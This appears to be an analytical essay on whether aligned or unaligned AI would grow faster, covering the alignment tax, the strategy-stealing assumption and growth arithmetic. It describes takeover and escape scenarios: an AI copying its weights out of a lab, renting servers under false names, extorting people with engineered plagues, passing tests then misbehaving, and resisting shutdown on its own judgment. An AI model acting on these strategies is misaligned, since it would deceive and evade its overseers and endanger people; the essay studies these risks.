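# The alignment tax and relative decline: whether aligned or unaligned AI grows more slowly

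## The question and the arithmetic of relative growth

An AI system is aligned when it tries to do what the humans it serves want. An unaligned system pursues goals, openly or in disguise, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Most research is about how to build aligned systems and recognise unaligned ones. A different question is which kind would grow faster if both existed at once, held resources and competed for more. The slower side would go into relative decline, meaning that its share of all resources or power would shrink even if the absolute amount it held kept rising.

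Either aligned or unaligned AI could plausibly grow more slowly. The work of keeping an AI aligned may slow the aligned side down. People check what the AI does before or after it acts (oversight), train it for safety, and want it to accept correction, redirection or shutdown (corrigibility). But the aligned side has human workers, courts, power grids and chip factories, and an unaligned AI has to manage without them or use deception to gain access to them. It also lacks legitimacy, the acceptance by law and the public that lets an actor own property, sign contracts, hire people and build. Perhaps both handicaps matter less than they seem, and neither side has a built-in advantage.

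Suppose a large human economy owns 100 units of resources: data centres, factories, power plants, money, and the aligned AI systems that do much of its work. The economy and its people make up the aligned side. A single unaligned AI owns one unit. It may have escaped from a laboratory and now rent servers under false names, or it may run a company that looks ordinary from outside. Both sides reinvest most of what they earn. The aligned side keeps its 100 to 1 lead if both grow at the same rate, but if the unaligned AI keeps growing somewhat faster, it eventually catches up.

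### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is whatever an AI or its owners give up in capability, speed, money or options to keep the AI aligned. In their reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, markovial and Dakara measure it relative to building an unaligned alternative. They note that the word "tax" can mislead, because it may take the form of developer time, extra computing power or weaker performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, which leaves nobody a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to all of the system's performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned AI and no useful AI.

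Technical papers often trace the idea to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) cites them for the term, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits them with the first study of the tax. The term is older. The first use quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is from a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave on 29 August 2019. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* gives the same history.

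*Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take longer by at least 50% or two years, whichever is less. The page argues from engineering analogies (most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding) and a list of specific delays. For example, if a human has to review every major action an AI takes, the AI can proceed only as fast as the human reviews them.

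Askell and colleagues measured the tax by giving language models of several sizes a long prompt made up of fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, then comparing test scores with and without it. On Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt and the two largest did better, while a test of word prediction showed a small loss. They headed that part of the paper "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* calls the favourable case an "alignment subsidy". The tax can therefore be negative in principle, and finding its sign and size requires evidence.

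### The strategy-stealing assumption

An alignment tax is a disadvantage only relative to what a rival can do, and the usual baseline for that comparison comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a counterpart strategy that wins a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence means money, computing power, territory, political standing and anything else that serves many different ends. Humans need it because they have not settled what they want from the far future. An AI with a fixed goal needs most of the same things first, so humans can "steal" its strategy by copying how it gets them, and decide later how to use them.

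The assumption is based on a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, each player chooses an action and then receives a non-negative share of a fixed total, with the shares adding up to one. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and knows the policy of everyone outside it. Then it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average.

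For the proof, let k be 100, so that the aligned coalition has 99% of the players and the unaligned coalition has 1%. The aligned coalition splits into 99 groups, each the same size as the unaligned coalition. Each group independently draws its moves from the same probability distribution that the unaligned coalition uses. Because the game is symmetric and all 100 groups are the same size and play the same way, each expects 1% of the total. The aligned coalition therefore expects 99% and the unaligned coalition 1%.

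The aligned groups can do this without forecasting or coordinating better than their opponent. Taylor worried that a small coalition could spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which would spoil any plan that depends on the whole majority keeping a secret. Splitting up avoids this problem because each group has to coordinate only within itself.

In some games a majority can do far better than its share. For example, if the total goes to whoever picks the most popular of many actions, a majority can agree on one at random without outsiders knowing which. But Taylor showed only that such games exist. Across all symmetric games, the theorem guarantees only that a large majority can get roughly its share. A commenter on the post pointed out that the guarantee can be no stronger, because in some games a coalition of nearly two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

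Applying the theorem to the world requires assuming that the majority knows the rival's policy well enough to imitate it. The right way to gain resources depends on an actor's position and what it already has, so the majority would have to adapt the rival's strategy to its own situation, and Taylor left open how it would do that. The theorem also assumes that the total is fixed, but a player that can threaten to destroy part of what everyone is competing for may extract concessions from players who would mind the destruction more.

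Christiano's post lists ways the assumption could fail, and he did not present it as an established fact. In the comments, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked whether the assumption was really a goal to work towards. Christiano replied that he meant it as a premise for arguments of the form "if strategy-stealing works, this AI leads to an acceptable outcome".

For growth, the assumption means that each unit of aligned resources can expand as fast as each unit of unaligned resources. The alignment tax directly challenges this. If an aligned group has to wait for a human signature before every large purchase, it is no longer an exact copy of its opponent, and the symmetry in Taylor's proof no longer holds. How much that matters depends on whether the tax is a one-off loss of resources, a lasting cut in the growth rate, or a refusal to use certain options at all.

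### What a tax does to a lead

Let A and U stand for the resources of the aligned and unaligned sides, and g_a and g_u for their continuous growth rates. With constant rates, the ratio R = A/U starts at R0 and changes as

R(t) = R0 × exp((g_a − g_u)t)

Only the difference between the two rates appears in the exponent. The aligned share of the total is s = A/(A + U). Because s/(1 − s) equals R, taking logarithms and differentiating gives the speed at which the share moves:

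ds/dt = s(1 − s)(g_a − g_u)

If the unaligned side grows faster, the two sides draw level after a time

T = ln(R0)/(g_u − g_a)

Suppose first that alignment costs the aligned side a fifth of everything it owns, once, and that both sides grow equally fast afterwards. The lead drops from 100:1 to 80:1 and stays there. The aligned share falls from 99.0% to 98.8%.

A one-off loss can be much bigger than that. Christiano granted that unaligned AI might care more about the long-term future than people do, and that this could give it a one-time advantage, but he held that the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing would not change. Wei Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value. These claims are compatible, because a single loss can be a disaster without starting a decline.

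The tax could instead cut the aligned side's growth rate by a fifth. If the rival grows at a continuous 60% a year, which multiplies its holdings by about 1.8 annually, the aligned side grows at 48%. The gap is 12 percentage points, so the lead lasts T = ln(100)/0.12, or about 38 years. If the rival grows at 600% a year, doubling about every six weeks, and the aligned side grows at 480%, the lead lasts about 3.8 years.

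| Years, rival at 60% | Years, rival at 600% | Aligned to unaligned resources | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 30 to 1 | 96.8% |
| 20 | 2 | 9 to 1 | 90.1% |
| 30 | 3 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.2% |
| 38.4 | 3.84 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 5 | 1 to 4 | 19.9% |

Halfway to the crossing, the aligned side still owns 91% of everything. Its share falls at a rate proportional to s(1 − s), which is tiny when one side owns nearly everything and largest when the sides are equal. Although the growth rates never change, the aligned share falls by about an eighth of a percentage point a year at the start and by three points a year near the crossing, so an observer who watched only shares would notice the trend late.

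At the slower rates, the crossing comes after 38.4 years if the aligned side suffers only the 20% growth cut. If it also loses 20% of its wealth, the crossing comes after 36.5 years, less than two years earlier.

By the time of the crossing in this example, the aligned side has grown a hundred-million-fold and its rival ten-billion-fold. When the tax removes a fraction τ of the growth rate, the rival has to multiply its holdings by R0^(1/τ) to catch up, where R0 is the aligned side's initial lead. With a lead of 100 and a 20% tax, that is 100 to the fifth power, whether growth is 60% a year or 600%. Faster growth does shorten the time available for a response. With a 50% tax, the rival needs to grow only 10,000-fold. If land, energy or matter run short before the crossing and growth stops on both sides, the aligned side keeps whatever lead it has left, so whether a modest tax leads to overtaking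 depends on how far growth can go. With the 20% tax, a rival that could expand only a million-fold before hitting such limits would leave the aligned side ahead by about 6 to 1.

An aligned AI may refuse to steal, defraud people, threaten them or deploy an untested system. These refusals have no formula of their own, because their effect depends on the option refused. Refusing an option that would have brought a poor return anyway puts the aligned side at no disadvantage. A one-time theft gives the rival a lump of resources, which acts like a one-off loss for the aligned side. Fraud that brings in resources every year raises the rival's growth rate. Some options, such as a disabling attack, could end the competition, and the growth formulas would then no longer apply.

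### Telling a lasting tax from a passing one

An alignment tax of a given percentage can have very different effects depending on when the aligned side incurs it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, separated the cost of developing an aligned model, the delay before its release, and its loss of performance. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so it would have been a smaller percentage of a larger model's development cost.

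Delay is more dangerous because the loss depends on how fast the rival is growing. The alignment pipeline for GPT-3 took about nine months, by Leike's account, and later models needed about three. If one side stood still for nine months while its rival grew at 60% a year, a 100 to 1 lead would fall to 64 to 1. If the rival grew at 600%, the lead would fall to 1.1 to 1. These are one-off losses, but a recurring delay lowers the growth rate itself. Adding three months to every twelve-month generation of AI slows growth by a fifth, the same cut as in the example above.

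Performance losses recur with every task. Leike proposed to measure them by the extra computing power that an aligned model needs to match its unaligned counterpart. If the aligned model has to produce two answers each time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%, and the same hardware does half the work. If growth depends entirely on that work, the growth rate also halves. But the tax need not apply to every task. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) proposes to reserve expensive, specialised agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk. If such an agent cost ten times as much and handled 1% of the work, total costs would rise by 9%. This approach depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance, and a mistake could cause losses greater than the savings.

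The size of the tax may also change as AI improves. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) distinguishes "once-and-done" problems, such as noisy signals, which engineers solved with error-correcting codes that now take few resources to apply, from "ongoing" ones, such as computer security, which needs fresh investment whenever the underlying technology changes. Cotton-Barratt expects most cases to mix the two, with necessary spending peaking and then falling to a lower level. If the tax varies, the growth gap must be added up over time, and the lead disappears when the total reaches ln(R0), which is 4.6 for a lead of 100 to 1. If the tax cut growth by 20% for ten years against a rival growing at 60% a year, the total would reach 1.2, and the lead would shrink to 30 to 1 and then hold.

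Growth also varies over time, which affects which rate to compare. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model families of AI systems that multiply through repeated cycles of training and deployment. Each AI either puts all its resources into making more copies or uses a fraction of them to serve humans. Lo and Zhao show that over many cycles the relative size of two families follows the difference between their growth rates, if each rate is the average of the logarithm of growth. Large losses lower this average much more than they lower the expected gain. For example, an actor that doubles its holdings in 95% of years and loses 99% of them in the other 5% has a long-run continuous growth rate of about 43%. A rival with a steady continuous rate of 50% will outgrow it, even though the first actor has the higher expected gain in any single year.

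In Lo and Zhao's model, a family that always serves humans and so makes 20% fewer new copies per cycle would lose a 100 to 1 lead over a purely selfish family in about 21 cycles if nothing ever went wrong and humans gave no rewards. With their cycle length of three months to a year, that is 5 to 21 years. The result can change if a shared failure, such as a power shortage, hits a whole family at once. If no family can restore itself and humans restore only the systems that served them, the first failure wipes out the selfish family. With a 2% chance of failure per cycle and the same 20% loss from always serving, the family that grows fastest in the long run spends a tenth of its activity serving humans. This depends on people being able to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart and on AI still needing their help, and either condition could lapse. Still, the possibility of such failures means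 that an alignment tax visible in every ordinary year does not by itself establish which side grows more slowly in the long run.

### Why the direction of decline matters

A side that expects to be weaker later may prefer to fight now, which is the basic motive for preventive war. If the aligned side is declining, humans have a reason to move against an unaligned AI while they are still many times stronger. At the slower rates in the example, they have decades to negotiate or reduce the tax, and at the faster rates they have less than four years. If the unaligned AI is declining, it has the motive to attack early, although it would be attacking from a position of weakness. If both grow at the same rate, neither has this motive. Because resource shares barely change in the early years, either side would have to act on a forecast of growth rates.

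## The case that human constraints make aligned AI the declining side

An aligned AI has to do everything an unaligned AI does to gain resources, while also keeping people alive, in charge and satisfied with its methods. An unaligned AI can help people when that helps it gain resources and stop when it doesn't. It can use any plan the aligned AI can, except those that need help people would refuse to an AI they knew to be hostile, and it can also use plans that the aligned AI must rule out. If this is right, the aligned AI can at best grow as fast as its rival, and any constraint that affects its growth makes it fall behind.

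Most of the specific constraints come from Christiano's list of eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He still considered the assumption a plausible default, but only four of the 23 readers who voted in a poll on the post gave it a better than even chance of being close enough to the truth to act on. The median answer was 28%. A poll of volunteers is weak evidence, and this one does not separate failures that would slow aligned growth from those that would cause a single loss.

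### Goals that are harder to aim at

Christiano worried most that people might learn to build smart AIs before they learn to build aligned ones. If every smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. People with other goals would then have no aligned AI to help them compete, not even a slow-growing one.

In a milder version, people can build aligned AI but find it harder. Lukas Finnveden noted in a comment on Christiano's post that it is easier to build AIs and institutions for goals that are easy to check, and easier to coordinate around simple goals. For example, a company can find out within a week whether an AI raised sales, but may need years to find out whether it left customers better off. This problem slows growth for as long as developers keep building if they have to solve it again for every new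 generation of AI, but causes only a one-time loss if they solve it once.

Christiano raised a similar worry about human institutions, which might come to serve short-term metrics because organisations that do so are easier to build. He thought institutions were too weak for this to matter much yet. A company with 10,000 employees may be smarter than any one of them, but most of its influence passes to people through wages and dividends. He was also less worried about values drifting from one human generation to the next, partly because he was inclined to let later generations decide for themselves. Either kind of drift could change what human influence is used for without slowing its growth.

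### People who need protection

An AI that serves people has to keep them alive, because they want to live and may need time to work out what else they want. Christiano pointed out that an AI that cared only about paperclips could exploit this by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. The aligned AI could not answer with the same threat, because a plague does not harm software. He added that AIs might instead be more vulnerable than people, since they depend on complex infrastructure that could be more fragile than an ecosystem. In an extreme case, the aligned side could store people and revive them later, though he thought most people would hate a world that required this and that things would almost certainly not get that bad.

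A successful attack or an extorted payment is a one-off loss, although a bad enough attack could end the competition. Defence takes resources continuously. Suppose that shielding everyone from engineered diseases takes 5% of the aligned side's resources today. If the amount needed depends only on the number of people, the share falls to 0.05% once the aligned side's resources have grown a hundredfold. If the amount rises with the rival's ability to attack, the share could stay at 5% and slow growth every year.

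An attacker may not need to harm anyone to redirect an aligned AI. Christiano observed that if an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, changing what Paul wants also changes what the AI does. People could protect themselves by cutting off contact with strangers, but they want to keep talking to each other and taking part in the world. An unaligned AI with a fixed goal does not have this weakness.

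A successful deception transfers resources once, but a permanent campaign of persuasion keeps transferring them. If the aligned side lost 1% of its resources to the unaligned side every year, an unaligned side that started with 1% of the total would own half of it after about 68 years, even if both sides grew equally fast. In the comments, Christiano worried that people might also willingly give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

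An aligned AI would also refuse gambles that could kill everyone, while an AI that did not care about human survival might accept them, for example by releasing a barely tested self-copying machine. Finnveden similarly noted that small groups have less reason to contribute to shared safety but benefit just as much when a larger group does. If profitable gambles kept arising, accepting them would raise the unaligned AI's growth rate.

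Christiano did not think recklessness was a big problem, because it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. He agreed with Wei Dai, though, that anyone who wanted a lifeless universe would have an advantage. A catastrophe may also stop a reckless rival before it catches up. In the earlier example, the rival that grew at 60% a year needed 38 years to catch up. If it ran a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, it would have about a one in three chance of causing one in that time. The catastrophe might not stop the rival, however, if it could survive without people.

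### Spending on the present

People want many things besides influence over the distant future. Christiano imagined a world in which humans hold 99% of resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%. The AI devotes everything it has to the future, while people devote only a tenth. Together they put 10.9% of all resources towards the future, 9.9% from people and 1% from the AI. The AI therefore provides about 9% of the total, which gives it roughly nine times the influence its wealth would suggest. This is the one-time advantage Christiano had granted to unaligned AI, and he thought a majority might recover even this, for instance by taxing savers.

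People could lose influence to the AI once or continuously, depending on how they spend. Suppose they start with a 99 to 1 lead in resources, put a tenth of their wealth into a fund that reinvests everything it earns, and spend the rest. The fund grows as fast as the AI, so the AI's share of long-run influence rises to 9% and stays there. Suppose instead that they spend nine-tenths of their income every year. If resources earn 60% a year, compounded continuously, the AI grows at 60% and the human side at 6%, and the lead disappears in about eight and a half years. But spending could stop rising once people had what they wanted. If it began at nine-tenths of income and stayed the same while income kept doubling, it would fall below a thousandth of income after ten doublings. The human side keeps growing substantially more slowly than the AI only if people's wants grow roughly in proportion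 to their wealth.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) consider a similar problem among human investors. The rich tend to save more than the poor and can earn higher returns. In the past this did not have to make inequality grow forever, because capital needed workers, and extra hammers lose value when there are not enough people to use them. If machines can replace the workers too, differences in saving and returns can keep compounding. Patel summarizes the result by saying that the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors in AI would end up controlling all the galaxies. An unaligned AI that spent nothing on comfort or leisure would be more patient than any of these investors.

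Trammell and Patel's remedy resembles the tax on savers. They call a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) raises complications with this claim, such as who ultimately pays the tax and whether countries can coordinate.

In the example where people spend nine-tenths of their income, a government would have to tax away nine-tenths of an unaligned AI's income every year to stop the AI's share from rising, unless the revenue made the aligned side grow faster. The government would also have to identify that income, which would be difficult if the AI posed as an ordinary company. A tax on all savers would reach such an AI, but it would also slow down the human savers who maintain the aligned side's share, unless the government reinvested the revenue.

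### Deference to people who make mistakes

Wei Dai's main objection to Christiano was that people often misjudge what would serve their goals. If an aligned AI respects those mistakes because it is corrigible, it will do much worse than an AI that understands the goals correctly and pursues them with superhuman skill. Unaligned AIs could also exploit the mistakes. For example, people might fail to understand a rival's subtle strategy and so be unable to copy it.

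*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) supports part of this case with a formal result. When a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows literal orders. But the inferring robot does worse if it is wrong about what the person cares about or how rational they are. The paper suggests that robots should decide when to obey but lean towards obedience.

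Christiano answered that an aligned AI would not need to see or understand the rival's plan. It could look for ways to gain flexible influence, using the same procedure that the rival used to find its plan. The user would not have to plan the details either. He had in mind an instruction more like "make me money, and make sure that I stay in control of it" than "start a car company".

He also said that corrigibility concerns people's preferences on reflection, which are roughly what they would want if they understood the situation and had thought it through. For example, a user cannot always tell who is in control, so an AI meant to keep the user in control cannot rely on the user's current impression.

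Wei Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier writing, which described AIs with much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Wei Dai suspected that "short-term preferences" had a narrow meaning in arguments about safety and a broad one in arguments about competitiveness. Christiano replied that the narrow designs were for one step of the training process. The final AI people used would learn from a smarter AI, whose estimates of which resources were valuable would reflect everything unaligned AIs knew.

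This reply did not settle whether people could shut an AI down at any time, which Wei Dai understood to be the original purpose of corrigibility. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI might resist being shut down if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people's reflective preferences might favour an AI that was not corrigible, but said that they might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, as a safeguard. Wei Dai added that the AI would also have to learn how its user would reflect, and whose reflection counted. Christiano agreed that the AI still had to be trying to do the right thing, and said that this was where people were most likely to fail.

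Wei Dai's last example was a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person knows the opponent is taking better positions but can do nothing about it except hand every move to an AI that plays purely to win. Christiano had already said he would have little time to continue, and the discussion stops there.

In the chess example, an aligned AI could still plan as well as its rival if the person handed over every move and kept only the right to stop the game. If the AI obeyed every order to stop, its corrigibility would hurt the aligned side only when the person stopped it by mistake. Obeying only the orders that its user would endorse on reflection would avoid this harm, but people would lose their protection against an AI that had misunderstood them. Neither Christiano nor Wei Dai showed how to avoid this trade-off, or estimated how often people's orders would differ from what they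 would want on reflection.

Mistaken orders would lower growth every year if people kept giving them, but the effect could be small. Suppose people interfere with one investment in ten and halve its return. The aligned side's growth rate is then 5% lower than it would otherwise be. A rival growing at the full rate would have to multiply its holdings by 10^40 to overcome a 100 to 1 lead, and both sides would almost certainly run out of matter and energy first.

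### Values that care only about growth

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the aligned side could be at a disadvantage because of what it values, even if engineers removed every technical drawback of alignment and AIs serving people worked as fast and planned as well as any others. His main example was an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

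An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to save resources, because it needs them to make paperclips. A locust-like agent has no such reason, so it might burn nearly everything in a new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Neither people nor the paperclip AI would copy this strategy, since it would destroy what they were competing for. They could agree with each other not to waste galaxies in a race, but neither could make such a deal with the locusts, because the locusts lose nothing they care about when resources are wasted.

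A 1% advantage in growth rate would hardly matter if both sides kept growing exponentially, because a rival that started 100 to 1 behind would have to grow by a factor of 10 to the 200th power to catch up. But in a race for unclaimed territory, whoever arrives first can take all of it. If two fleets leave together and one is 1% faster, the faster one reaches every distant galaxy first. The aligned side, if slower, could keep what it already had and gain almost nothing else.

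The outcome also depends on how easy territory is to defend. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80%, since distances are so great that a small part of a galaxy's resources could protect the rest. A defensive advantage would help the aligned side keep its galaxies, but it would also help the locusts keep any they reached first.

Carlsmith also discussed less exotic disadvantages, including the refusal to lie or steal. An aligned AI may reject an efficient method because it causes suffering, or take time to reflect when a rival would simply act. It may also spend resources in each generation to make sure that its successors keep its values, while a rival that does not care what its successors want can use those resources elsewhere. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai had suggested that an unaligned AI might even choose methods that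 make simulated minds suffer so that people would not copy those methods. Christiano was not sure that this was possible.

Carlsmith conceded that he had picked the rival's values to suit his argument, and that real competition might never produce them. But he thought there could be pressure in that direction, because an agent that starts to want growth for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over agents that want it for something else. He concluded that the best futures would probably require limits on this kind of competition, but warned that the power to impose them could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

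### Selection among many AIs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition could produce unaligned AIs even if nobody sets out to build them. Natural selection needs three conditions: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs meet all three if companies adapt them to different tasks, base new models on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

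For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI may seldom break the law, but it can do so when the profit is large and detection is unlikely. Other companies would then copy the more profitable system. To save money, people may also stop checking an AI's work after months without finding a mistake. An AI built into a company's daily operations is also harder to switch off, so it is more likely to stay in use and become the basis for later versions.

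Hendrycks calls the extreme version of this "fitness convergence". If AIs could rewrite their own values, those that valued their own spread above all else would outcompete the rest. This could lead to something like Carlsmith's locusts without anyone designing them.

The general argument uses the Price equation from evolutionary theory. In the equation's simplest form, the average level of a trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the growth rate. With only two kinds of AI, the aligned share s changes at the rate s(1 − s)(g_a − g_u), the same formula as before. Selection is the change in shares that results when one kind grows faster, so it is not an extra force on top of the alignment tax. Hendrycks adds that companies on the aligned side may keep loosening the constraints on their own systems, creating new rivals. The aligned share could then fall even if there were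 no unaligned AI at the start.

AIs might also evolve to cooperate, as animals and people did, but Hendrycks argued that the usual causes of cooperation would mostly lead AIs to help each other. AIs would gain from returning people's favours only while people had something to offer, and he noted that people rarely cooperate with ravens. AIs that favoured their relatives would favour other AIs, which they resemble more than they resemble people. He had more hope for well-designed incentives, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and coalitions of AIs and humans that restrain selfish AIs.

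Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to keep, and they may choose obedient and peaceful ones, as farmers do with animals. Even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AIs if customers do not want them. Boudry later granted in *Why AI is not about to go feral* (Quillette, 2026) that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in living things.

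The disagreement is therefore largely about who does the selecting. As long as people do, they can reward good behaviour, but only behaviour they can recognise, and an AI might behave well during a test and badly afterwards. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software lowered emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Domestication also stops working on any AI that can pay for its own servers and copy itself.

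In December 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned a different step in the argument, the claim that fierce competition destroys every value except growth. Plankton have long competed fiercely, and no single kind has replaced the others. Energy that an organism uses for one ability is not available for another, and when one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. Millidge argued that human kindness and anger at cheats also evolved under competition, because groups that cooperate can beat individuals who do not. AIs might cooperate even better than people, since they could exchange thoughts directly, remember past behaviour for longer and inspect each other for signs of deceit.

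Millidge expected such values to arise only among agents that have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, deal with each other repeatedly and can catch cheats. He acknowledged that these conditions could fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, if AIs merged, or if they could work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them.

If Millidge is right, an unaligned strategy may lose its advantage as it becomes common, because others learn to counter it. The aligned share could then stop falling well before reaching zero. But AIs that cooperate with each other and have values that people recognise won't necessarily do what people want. Millidge had only tentative ideas about how people would keep a place in such a world, such as connecting human brains directly to AI systems. His argument is better evidence against a future of mindless growth than against a falling share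 for humans and the AIs that serve them.

### When the losses would recur

For any of these mechanisms to cut growth year after year, the constraint has to affect how the aligned side gains resources. A plan to spend a fortune on parks a thousand years from now barely slows growth before then. The cost also has to keep pace with the aligned side's wealth. Consumption keeps pace if people always consume the same fraction of their income, and defence spending does if attackers always improve as fast as defenders. The rival also has to avoid similar costs and be able to use its extra options repeatedly. Fraud, for example, stays profitable only if victims, banks and courts never learn to prevent it.

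The combined loss of growth also has to be large enough for a rival to catch up before growth runs into physical limits. Suppose defence reduces aligned AI's growth rate by 5%, mistaken orders by another 5%, and spending on the present by 20%. Together they reduce it by about 28%, and a rival that starts 100 to 1 behind has to grow about 16-million-fold to catch up. Without the spending, the reduction is just under 10%, and the rival has to grow by a factor of more than 10^20. The case for aligned decline therefore needs at least one large loss that people cannot or will not reduce, or many moderate ones that last.

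## The case that dependence on human society makes unaligned AI the declining side

An unaligned AI has handicaps of its own. It may have to trade under a false name, pay people to act for it, and abandon its servers when someone gets suspicious. Suppose these handicaps cut its growth rate by 30%, while alignment cuts its rival's by 20%. If either could otherwise grow at 60% a year, the aligned side grows at 48% and the unaligned AI at 42%. With continuous compounding, a 100 to 1 lead widens to 1,000 to 1 in about 38 years. The unaligned AI declines relative to its rival throughout, even though its holdings grow ten-million-fold.

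The argument that unaligned AI would decline relative to aligned AI rests on four disadvantages: it would start with far fewer resources, need human skill and labour, have no legal standing, and have to hide from people or withstand their attempts to stop it. If unaligned AI grows faster, its smaller start only delays when it catches up. For it to fall further behind, the other three disadvantages have to persist and together slow its growth more than the alignment tax slows the growth of aligned AI.

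### The starting gap

*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) begins with a simple story of an AI takeover. A firm called Alpha spends a trillion dollars to build Alice, an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do most of the work people can). Alice escapes by copying itself onto the internet. Because it faces no alignment tax, it outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world.

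The weak point of this story, as they note, is that Alpha starts with 100 to 1,000,000 times Alice's resources, so the tax would have to be very large for Alice to catch up. Suppose Alice could grow a million-fold before running out of land, energy or matter. If Alpha started with 100 times Alice's resources, Alice would catch up only if the tax cut Alpha's growth rate by at least a third. If Alpha started with 1,000,000 times Alice's resources, the tax would have to stop Alpha's growth altogether.

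Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. If unethical methods let the employee's money double relative to the fund's every year, the employee catches up in about 13 years, because multiplying by 10,000 takes a little over 13 doublings.

They describe this as a "2x higher yearly growth rate", which could also mean a return of 10% where the fund earns 5%. A commenter called Hoagy calculated that the employee would then need 189 years. The correct figure is about 198, because the employee gains on the fund by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year, which is 4.8% rather than 5%. By then each would own nearly $16 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world today.

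Hoagy also pointed out that investors can grow by persuading other people to invest with them, not only by reinvesting their own profits. The large index funds gathered trillions of dollars this way with only small advantages in price. An unaligned AI could do the same, but only if people trusted it or the company it hid behind.

### What the escaped model is worth

Xu and Shulman then argue that the gap is much smaller than it looks, because the employee in their analogy also knows the fund's trading strategies. This knowledge may be worth closer to 10% of the fund's total wealth than 0.01%. An employee who starts 10 to 1 behind, rather than 10,000 to 1, would catch up in about three years by doubling relative to the fund each year, or in about 50 years by earning 10% returns against the fund's 5%.

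Alice has a similar asset in its weights, the numbers that Alpha's trillion-dollar training run produced. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Alice could offer the weights to Beta, a company that wants to enter Alpha's market. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times its training cost, that competition between Alpha and Beta halves the available profits, and that Beta wins 10–50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta.

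The lower figure is 10% of half a trillion dollars. The same steps at the upper end give half of $1.5 trillion, or $750 billion, so Xu and Shulman seem to have left out competition there. Even the lower figure may be too high. Another commenter, Ben Pace, noted that two sellers can undercut each other until the price reaches the cost of production, which would eliminate much more than half the profits. Xu replied that in theory the price should fall to the cost of supplying one more copy, which is very low for software, but had found no data on what happens in practice.

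Courts might also punish Beta for using stolen software, and customers might prefer Alpha or distrust a model that had escaped. But Beta might be in a country where Alpha cannot sell, or own robots and chip factories that make the model more useful.

The weights would be worth far more if AI came to do most of the world's work. Xu and Shulman expect that investors who anticipated this would bid up the price of computers and the pay of researchers until training a powerful model returned perhaps three times its cost, but not thirty. Enormous sums would then go into AI, and the market for models like Alice would be a moderate fraction of the world's wealth. Alice's weights would be a valuable part of that market, and Alice would have them wherever it went.

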